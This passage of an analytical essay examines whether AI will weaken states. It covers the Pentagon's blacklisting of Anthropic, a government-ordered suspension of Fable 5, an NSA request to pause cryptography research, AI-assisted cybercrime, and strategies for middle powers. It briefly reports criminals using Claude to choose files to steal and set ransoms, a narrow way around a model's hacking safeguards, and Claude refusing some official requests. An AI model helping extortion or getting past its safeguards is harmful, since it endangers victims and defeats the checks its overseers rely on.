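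Wars in which rebels used drones give this view mixed support. In late 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies in Myanmar used adapted commercial drones to help overrun more than a hundred army posts. The army then bought thousands of drones and jammers, mostly from China, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. In Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used home-made drones in the offensive that toppled the government in December 2024, though the government's soldiers had mostly stopped fighting and its Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere. The group's leader then became president and began rebuilding an army. Rebels who win usually want to run the state, so overthrowing a government does not necessarily weaken the state.

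Sims's best example is the Houthi movement in Yemen, which American airstrikes haven't defeated. But Iran has armed the Houthis for years. Great powers and regional powers often supply rebels in each other's neighbourhoods, and this may do more than cheap drones to spread the grey zones Sims expects.

Sims suggests the Hudson's Bay Company as a model for companies that govern such places. It raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with indigenous peoples across a large part of North America. But it ruled under a royal charter, and in 1870 its territory passed to Canada in return for £300,000 and some land. Sims describes it as private rule on behalf of a dominant power. A company that governed part of Yemen with American backing would therefore extend American influence, and Yemen's government would lose power.

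### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Washington's disputes with AI companies in 2026 are the best available test of whether companies can defy a great power. The longest is over the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account to the court. By that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy, and in September 2025 it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

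The talks broke down, and in early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic later said this had cost it billions of dollars in business.

The government says a supplier must not decide what the armed forces may do. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April, "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief", in a post that MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quoted. Anthropic says that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, and that Congress wrote the law to keep out hostile foreign suppliers.

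Courts have accepted parts of both positions. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, threw out one of the two designations and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was concerned with sabotage by foreign enemies, not with an American company that openly limits its product.

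There was fairly little evidence that Claude had failed the military. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. Claude had refused some official requests, but Anthropic later fixed those problems. The court's majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lawyers quoted in The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) think the ruling could let the government use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse.

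So the Pentagon could punish Anthropic but could not make it supply Claude without limits. Segal points out that the military was using Claude in operations against Iran even as it blacklisted the company. Having other suppliers helped the Pentagon. OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. In Cotra's scenario there would be no second company to turn to, because the others' models would be too weak.

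### Stopping a release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including people inside the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night.

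US officials gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence services might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

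Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government's concern to be a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Government testers had spent weeks probing the safeguards before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Anthropic still agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and open process.

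Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious use. The government therefore gained a lasting say in what Anthropic releases.

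Critics suspected other motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system and linked it to the quarrel over military use. That link is plausible, because Judge Lin later found retaliation in the Pentagon case. But it can't explain the whole policy, because the government then put similar pressure on OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel.

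On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a wide release on July 8. It reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August but kept it secret.

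The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI is outgrowing the law in democracies and dictatorships alike. Courts can decide whether a company broke the law when it copied books to train a model, but they have much more trouble with an autonomous agent that holds its own digital money and runs on computers in many countries, because it isn't a legal person and no punishment affects it. In June, though, the government was on uncertain legal ground with its order to Anthropic. Experts told Reuters that export rules don't cover software that customers use over the internet, and the Commerce Department had apparently never used this power before. Just Security, a law journal, had predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory licensing without a basis in statute. But Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the order achieved most of its purpose even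 though its legality remained in doubt.

The summer's events also went against Cotra's first remedy, which is for companies to sell whatever they use internally so that nobody has secret access to a much stronger model. When a government delays a release, perhaps for good reasons, the company's own staff have better AI than its customers for longer. Companies sometimes restrict access themselves. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers after deciding that those abilities had reached its "critical" threshold.

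### The request to pause cryptography research

The government has had less success in controlling research inside the companies. While testing unreleased models during 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, then asked both companies to stop this work and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of a New York Times story.

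VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. He also reports that the companies had not broken internet encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that newer encryption standards were unaffected. They announced no pause and wrote, "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the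 testing continues. The White House shared the statement approvingly, so the disagreement did not become an open conflict.

The NSA has tried to discourage private research before. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' association that publishing work on cryptography might break export law. The inventors of RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods, published their work anyway. Today the agency has more influence. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force began by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

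Even so, the government seems to have learned of these weaknesses from the companies. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that when the government urged organisations on December 2 to replace their encryption sooner, it relied on discoveries the companies had disclosed and assessed the danger with them. The NSA may have known more than it admitted. British government mathematicians worked out a method equivalent to RSA in 1973 and kept it secret until 1997. But if the NSA already had the same results and the people to extend them, it would have had less need for a dedicated team inside each company.

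In these disputes, American officials have been able to stop or delay a release within hours or days, and to bar a company from military work. They have not been able to produce comparable models, which limits how much pressure they can put on companies. RANE warned in June that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win customers abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point about adversaries in December. Companies can therefore argue against government control by citing the same rivalry that gives officials a reason for it.

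Segal thinks that in China, by contrast, the Communist Party is clearly in command of technology companies, and that the stability of this relationship is a Chinese advantage. In November 2020, for instance, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. But controlling a company does not let the party control a model whose weights the company has published, because nobody can recall the model from everyone who has downloaded it.

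### Criminals and the state's protection

Washington's control over releases therefore does little about people who attack with open-weight models. Criminals were using AI well before the disputes of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort the victims, with the model choosing which files to take and how much ransom to demand. Another, with little technical skill, used Claude to build ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it to others.

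In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away. In late August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

Attacks did increase that autumn. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that they had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. AI probably contributed to many of these breaches. On December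 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled attackers had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

This is good evidence that AI helps criminals but weak evidence that they are taking power from states. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Most criminals want money and have no wish to take over the institutions they rob. The American government has also expanded in response. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and companies (The National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

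A small state is less able to respond. In April 2022, before criminals had much help from AI, a ransomware gang called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and disabled its tax and customs systems for weeks. The new president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica kept its territory and its government, but it couldn't collect taxes normally, and in 2023 the United States gave it $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences. If criminals' AI keeps improving, more governments may need that kind of help, and it will probably have to come from the few companies whose models are good enough to find security flaws before the criminals do.

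## The view that only one or two states stay independent

Nearly all the companies that could provide such help are American or Chinese, and either government can order its companies to stop serving foreigners. Washington did so in June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Some writers expect this dependence to spread until only the United States and China, or only one of them, can make its own decisions. Other states would lose their independence from these powers, though they would probably keep their borders and their seats at the United Nations.

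### A race with three endings

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works through this argument, assuming that no international agreement stops countries from developing dangerous AI and concentrating on the case in which progress is fast. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive advantage over everyone else. Each great power therefore has a strong reason to put the state's resources into reaching superintelligence first, and to see a rival's success as total defeat.

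The race ends in one of three ways. One great power may win and dominate the world permanently. People may lose control of the AI they have built, which in the model leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or a great power that is about to lose may attack its rival's AI programme and start a major war. An attack is more likely if the leader can't hide its progress, because a well-informed rival can tell when it has its last chance to attack. Good information leads to war here, as in Powell's account of preventive war, whereas Kreps worried that ignorance would.

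Middle powers can do little about any of these outcomes because they are too small to compete and their means of pressure are weak. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips, chipmaking machines or memory, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the great powers will build their own supply chains within a few years. Countries such as France could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but a rival might not believe them, because nobody could say exactly which step in AI research would cross the line and there would be no way to start with a smaller punishment.

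The remaining option is to join one great power and hope that it wins, a strategy called the Vassal's Wager in the model. For this to work, the patron has to develop advanced AI first, avoid a war with its rival, keep control of its AI, and afterwards respect the independence of allies who can no longer resist it. If a government gives each of these a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have gone well, the chance of all four is 24 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 66 percent.

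A neutral country would also suffer from a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, so these odds don't show that joining a patron is a mistake. They mainly show how little a middle power controls. An ally might at least help its preferred patron win, or get better treatment afterwards.

The model is least useful for predicting how a winner would behave. In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs and about half of the world's industrial production. It occupied Japan and much of western Germany, then restored their sovereignty in 1952 and 1955. But it wanted both as allies against the Soviet Union, and a winner without a rival would have no such reason for restraint. Smaller countries sometimes benefited from the Cold War by playing one side against the other, as Egypt did when it got Soviet money for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer. Middle powers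 may therefore be safer if nobody wins the rivalry than if a friendly patron does.

If AI progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the model predicts much less, because no single factor then decides the outcome. Even then, according to the model, foreign companies might automate large parts of a middle power's economy and leave its government with less bargaining power, and weaker AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or help foreigners manipulate voters. Fast progress is therefore easier to forecast, but only if the leader's advantage keeps growing, which the record since 2023 does not yet show.

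### A world government without conquest

A country might also come to dominate the others without fighting them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers will produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Economic growth could then keep accelerating, which could turn a country's small lead into a large one.

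A country one step ahead of another keeps the same proportional lead under ordinary exponential growth, but that lead widens under accelerating growth. In the paper's example, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, one a step ahead of the other. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower after one step and about 150 times as large after two.

The leader could use its temporary advantage to claim things that others would find hard to take back, such as mineral deposits, sites for solar farms on the high seas, or resources in space. Russia did something similar when it expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and it still benefits from that land. If one country or coalition became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, it could become a world government in practice, even if it didn't abolish the other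 states.

Major powers might instead agree to create a global government, to manage rapid change and stop racing each other. Either kind of world government could last a very long time, because it would have no rivals. Waltz and Tilly both thought that rivals punish badly run states, and a world government would face no such punishment.

The example depends on the follower staying a full step behind, but followers can usually copy, trade and invest. Factories, mines and power lines also take time to build, no matter how good the designs are. The calculation shows how a lead could grow under accelerating growth, but it is not evidence that real economies will follow that curve.

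### Threat and the number of states

The economists Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, reached a related conclusion without reference to AI. They asked how many countries the world would have if people could redraw borders by voting. In their theory, large countries spread the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but more of their people live far from the capital, in distance or in outlook, and dislike what the government does.

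The threat of conflict favours large countries for two reasons. Defence costs less per head when more people share the bill, and people in a large country have fewer dealings with foreigners that could turn into disputes. Let *K* be the fixed cost of a government, *g* how much people mind being far from it, *p* the chance that a dealing between foreigners leads to conflict, and *e* the amount at stake for each person. The number of countries is then the whole number closest to:

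√((*g* − *pe*) / 2*K*)

Suppose *K* is 1, *g* is 200 and *e* is 192.

| Chance of conflict (*p*) | Number of countries | Defence spending per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 58 |
| 1 | 2 | 48 |

In the last two rows, when the chance of conflict falls from 1 to 0.75, the world splits from two countries into five and each person pays more for defence. Alesina and Spolaore used this result to explain why military spending fell less than people had hoped after the Cold War.

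Conflict in this model includes cold wars and hard bargaining over trade, so a long rivalry between the United States and China should mean fewer and larger countries. AI could also change the fixed cost of government, *K*. If every independent state needed its own frontier AI, and this quadrupled *K*, the world with an even chance of conflict would have four countries instead of seven. But if AI made ministries and tax offices cheaper to run, *K* would fall and small countries would find independence easier.

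The historical record only partly fits the theory. The United Nations grew from 159 members in 1990 to 189 in 2000, as the theory predicts when tension is falling. But it had already grown from 51 members in 1945, during the Cold War, mostly because the European empires broke up. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the 1990s, because the collapse of the Soviet Union both created new states and was a main reason the threat of war fell.

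Alesina and Spolaore acknowledged that border votes are unrealistic in a time of global conflict and that their model left out alliances. Small members of an alliance can rely on the defence spending of large ones, so a country need not merge with a neighbour to be safe. Alesina and Spolaore suggested partly interpreting the model's "countries" as groups of allies. Under that interpretation, rivalry produces larger blocs, but the number of states may hardly change.

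International law also affects the number of states. Spolaore and Alesina (2005), in *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries*, found that better-defined property rights between countries can lead to more and smaller states. If great powers became less willing to respect borders, small states would lose some of the protection that lets them stay small.

### Four worlds for middle powers

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) ask how middle powers should act before they know which future they face. Their scenarios depend on how quickly the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the top models outperform cheap ones that any country can get, such as open-source models.

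Fast progress with a large premium leads to a scenario called Chokepoint World. More compute brings dramatic gains, companies learn to stop rivals from distilling their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington restricts the best systems much more tightly than it did in June 2026, because they are also powerful weapons. American companies gain most, and China falls further behind. Middle powers gain if they supply something the United States can't do without, and lose access if they have nothing to withhold.

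If progress is fast but cheap models keep up with the best ones, the world is closer to the Transform or Die scenario. Nobody can deny a country good AI, so how well it does depends on whether its companies and ministries can reorganise quickly enough. Countries that rely on office work for foreign clients, as the Philippines does with its call centres, would be in danger. So would governments with weak cyber defences, because criminals could get the same models.

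In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium is large. The best systems would remain scarce, and close US allies could expect better systems than other countries. But governments would have time to negotiate, and falling one tier behind would do less damage than in Chokepoint World. In Adopt for Advantage, the mildest scenario, progress is slow and the premium is small. AI would spread much as electricity did, and countries that used it well would grow richer without much threat to anyone's independence.

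Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the world can move between these scenarios and that the variables are linked, since scaling up compute can produce both fast progress and a larger lead. A lag of a few months also matters more when AI improves quickly. Progress is now clearly fast, and open-weight models still trail by some months. Transform or Die and Chokepoint World are therefore the two most likely descriptions of the next few years, and fast progress itself makes Chokepoint World more likely.

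According to the study, a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Governments that can't tell which future is coming can also keep several options open and gather information. But waiting for certainty is risky because a chokepoint position can take decades to build, which also makes the advice hard to follow. Taiwan's success in chips came from investments it made in the early 1980s. ASML, the Dutch maker of circuit-printing machines, was founded in 1984 and took more than thirty years to bring its most advanced kind of machine into volume production.

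### Withholding supplies and buying access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that if AI becomes a security technology, trade alone will not protect countries that already hold a chokepoint. They may need AI systems close to the best available to defend themselves against AI-powered attacks, and the great powers may restrict access to those systems. Leicht therefore recommends using chokepoints for strategic as well as economic leverage.

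The prediction that great powers will replace foreign suppliers within a handful of years may underestimate this leverage. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for making them. The United States could probably move faster, because ASML already makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego.

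American control over such parts limits Dutch leverage. The Netherlands blocked the sales to China under pressure from Washington, so the best-known use of this chokepoint served a great power's aims. A ban would also take a long time to have an effect, because factories can keep making chips with the machines they have, while in Chokepoint World a decisive shift might take only months. South Korea could have a faster effect by withholding high-bandwidth memory, which every new AI chip needs, but it relies on American troops for its defence against North Korea.

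A state that uses a chokepoint could provoke the treatment it is trying to prevent. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht treats controls on ASML's exports as a desperate move that governments might make if they realized too late how fast AI was advancing.

An access bargain relies on shared interests more than threats. AI needs factories, workers and customers to be useful, and most of these are outside the United States. An article in Forethought's newsletter concludes that other countries could receive much of the economic gain if they kept access to the best models. It recommends that they host secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI widely so that cutting them off is expensive, and buy shares in the companies. Countries with nuclear weapons should make sure they would survive a first strike.

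States can also offer other things in exchange. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to cheap energy in the Gulf states and to the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland, which reduce the electricity that data centres use.

These bargains are weak because they are usually made with a company, but its government can decide to cut off access. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers in June, yet it cut them off the same night it was ordered to. Owning shares gives no protection against such an order, because shareholders cannot vote down an export control. That is true even of a one percent stake in Anthropic, which was worth about $17.5 billion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

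Data centres abroad are also exposed to attack. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. A host country might gain access to AI but also become a target in someone else's war.

### Building a model together

Middle powers could avoid asking for access if they built a frontier model themselves. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that states that adopt American or Chinese AI become dependent on suppliers that could steal their data, withhold new capabilities or impose unfair terms. States that hold back may fall behind in wealth and military power. The paper proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI talent and resources, pool them.

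In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The coalition would set up something very like a private AI company, hire leading engineers, give them enormous amounts of compute and leave them alone. Each member would appoint one official to deal with the company. Leicht compared the spending to buying warplanes, which no government expects to earn back their cost.

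The cost is affordable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a similar group of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.3 percent of their combined annual output of almost $40 trillion. Over four years, the total would equal the announced budget of the American Stargate project.

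American retaliation is a bigger obstacle. Leicht thinks Washington might impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence, block sales of Nvidia chips or cut off the AI coding tools that the engineers would need. The coalition would have to threaten to restrict its own exports to the American chip industry in response. Its members would need to be ready for a serious economic conflict with a country that protects most of them militarily, and to stay united through it. Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen.

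Catching up also takes time. Airbus, the usual example of governments pooling their money to challenge an American industry, succeeded, but it started in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests betting on a different approach to AI, such as models for robots, which might let latecomers avoid some of the leaders' costs. If the bet failed, the members would have spent their money and still need access to American models.

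As a fallback, Leicht proposes that each country identify what would remain scarce if intelligence became cheap, and build up that part of its economy. He admits that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild such industries at home. His proposal aims to prevent a slow, irreversible decline in which a country waits for a great power to annex it or lose interest in it.

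### Sovereign AI and fast adoption

Most governments that talk about sovereign AI want something less ambitious than a frontier model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereign AI strategies as ones that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. A country might train specialised models, run foreign ones on its own computers, or commit to one great power in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The last option fits the definition poorly, because the country has little to bargain with if its patron changes the terms. The European Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, despite their close relationship.

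Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers buy AI products from one another. Binding promises from several governments would give small suppliers data from real use and a reliable income, which would help them borrow. The purchases could take place within American-led supply-chain initiatives where interests align and outside them where they don't. This is cheaper than building a frontier model and less likely to provoke Washington. But the governments might get worse products, and the suppliers would still need foreign chips.

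Even people who support open-source AI tend to think poorly of national models. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that models a country builds from scratch soon fall behind and become obsolete, and that much of AI's value lies in its applications. Segal doubts that middle powers can achieve AI sovereignty if model development keeps requiring vast amounts of energy, compute and capital.

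The Austrian Institute for International Affairs is more hopeful in *The Great AI Game*. It argues that second-tier states can get AI good enough for strategic purposes without building it, because open models have regularly caught up with earlier frontier models within months. It adds that this depends on the contest between companies protecting their models and others trying to copy them. The argument is convincing for tax offices and hospitals but weaker for cyber defence, where a government with a seven-month-old model may face an attacker with a new one.

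Leicht and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers should stop regretting a race they could never win. These countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, because unlike poorer countries they have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns countries against assuming that AI will be available everywhere and against building their own models, and recommends a deliberate plan for importing AI.

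Faster adoption makes a country richer but also more dependent. Forethought thinks this protects the customer, because a supplier will not want to lose a large market, while *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that customers will lose diplomatic leverage. Which view is right depends on who would suffer more from a break. Suppose an American AI company earns 5 percent of its revenue in a country whose hospitals, banks and tax offices all run on its models. Cutting the country off would cost the company that revenue, but could paralyse the country within a day. The prospect of losing those sales would deter the company, but it might not deter the US government if it had a political reason to cut the country off.

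Adoption looks best if several suppliers compete and customers can switch between them. In a separate paper, Chatham House expects that trends including a boom in military and dual-use technology will make the AI industry more fragmented and hard for one or two countries to dominate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on American strategy, similarly describes Washington's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. If so, the United States may have to offer better terms than it could impose in 2026. The evidence on compute still points toward concentration, since the two great powers account for most of the world's supply.

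### When dependence becomes loss of sovereignty

Relying on a stronger country doesn't by itself end a state's independence. More than thirty countries, among them Germany, Japan and South Korea, count on American nuclear weapons for protection, yet they write their own laws and often disagree with Washington. In 1966 France left the military command of NATO, the American-led alliance, and told foreign troops to leave its territory, and they did. Two years later Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which had defied Moscow much less than France had defied Washington. Both countries belonged to an alliance dominated by a great power, but only France could defy that power without severe consequences.

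Even the milder kind of dependence has sometimes decided important matters. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound, and Britain stopped the operation. In the 1970s American pressure made South Korea abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme. In March 2025 Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, then restored them about a week later when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal, though Ukraine did not give up its territorial claims. In each case the weaker state gave way on one decision but continued to make most of its other decisions itself.

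A state that depends on a foreign supplier loses sovereignty when the supplier can overrule decisions the state considers vital and the state can't find a substitute before the damage is done. A state that loses nuclear protection usually has some time to replace it. If the United States withdrew its protection from Japan, Japan would be in more danger, but it could still govern itself while it looked for other means of defence. A country whose tax collection, payments and air defence ran on a foreign model might have only hours to find a substitute if it lost access.

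AI suppliers can also influence smaller decisions than a nuclear patron can. Gupta notes that an army using foreign AI takes on the design assumptions, training data and operating limits that another country's engineers chose. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones sent to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. In 2026 the American firm Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request, so other countries lost a way of checking events in the war. Gupta thinks a middle power will depend somewhat on foreign military AI whether it aligns with one great power, buys from several suppliers or builds its own.

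Britain's nuclear weapons show how much the form of dependence matters. Britain draws its missiles from a stock shared with the United States, which maintains them in Georgia, but a British submarine can fire them without American permission. The Trident Commission, a cross-party panel, estimated in 2014 that the force would last months rather than years if American cooperation ended completely. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is in a similar position because it can keep using the model until its chips fail or its rivals' AI makes the model useless. A government that reaches the model through an American company's servers needs that company's cooperation and Washington's consent every day.

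## The view that states adapt and survive

Some scholars expect states to adapt to AI by changing their institutions enough to keep their capacity and independence. Britain has similarly kept control of most of its decisions while relying on American missiles since the 1960s. Scholars can hold this view and still think AI is important. States have survived several technologies that people expected to undermine them, and very few have disappeared since 1945.

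### Railways, nuclear weapons and the internet

In the nineteenth century, private companies controlled railways that whole economies came to depend on. Prussia bought most of its private lines, starting in 1879. The United States left its railways privately owned but set up a commission in 1887 to regulate them, and the government ran them itself for 26 months during and after the First World War.

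Nuclear weapons looked like a more basic threat to the state. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued that the territorial state had depended on keeping enemies out, and that no border could stop nuclear bombers and missiles. Eleven years later he wrote that he doubted this forecast and that territory seemed to be regaining importance.

In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. China later filtered what its people could read online. Other governments took longer to adjust. American states could not make most online shops without local premises collect sales tax until a Supreme Court ruling in 2018.

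These cases are fairly good evidence against the forecast that companies will take power from states, since the railways were among the largest companies of their time. They are weaker evidence about governments that no longer need their people, because railways carried soldiers to the front but did not replace them.

### Public spending since 1870

Governments grew a great deal while these technologies spread. *The Size of Government* (Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi, 2020) gives average public spending for today's rich countries.

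| Date | Public spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| About 1870 | 11.1 |
| Just before the Second World War | 23.4 |
| 1960 | 27.9 |
| 1980 | 43 |
| 2000 | 42.7 |
| 2017 | 43.9 |

The world wars explain part of the rise, but the fastest growth, about 15 percentage points in 20 years, came in peacetime after 1960, when many governments built universal welfare systems. Social spending rose from less than 1 percent of GDP in the late nineteenth century to almost a quarter in 2016.

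Average government spending as a share of GDP has barely moved since 1980, although the internet and global trade spread and many people expected states to shrink. Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain did each cut spending by more than 5 percent of GDP in the 1990s. Governments have also expanded quickly in emergencies. During the 2008 financial crisis, spending rose by 4 to 11 percent of GDP, depending on the country, and then fell again. A government facing sudden mass unemployment from AI could presumably also raise spending for a while.

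One weakness of this evidence is that it covers only countries that turned out well. Austria was among the biggest spenders in 1960, at around 35 percent of GDP. The long-run average does not show the upheavals of the preceding half century, when Austria's empire broke up, Germany annexed the country and the Allies occupied it until 1955.

Spending is also a better measure of a government's size than of whom it serves. Most of the growth in spending went to people whose work, taxes and votes governments needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments looked after their people because they needed them, spending could still fall after this growth.

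### How often states have died

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, defines state death in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, Korea died when Japan annexed it in 1910, but Somalia did not die when its government collapsed in 1991. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) starts from the fact that nearly half the states that existed in 1816 no longer do.

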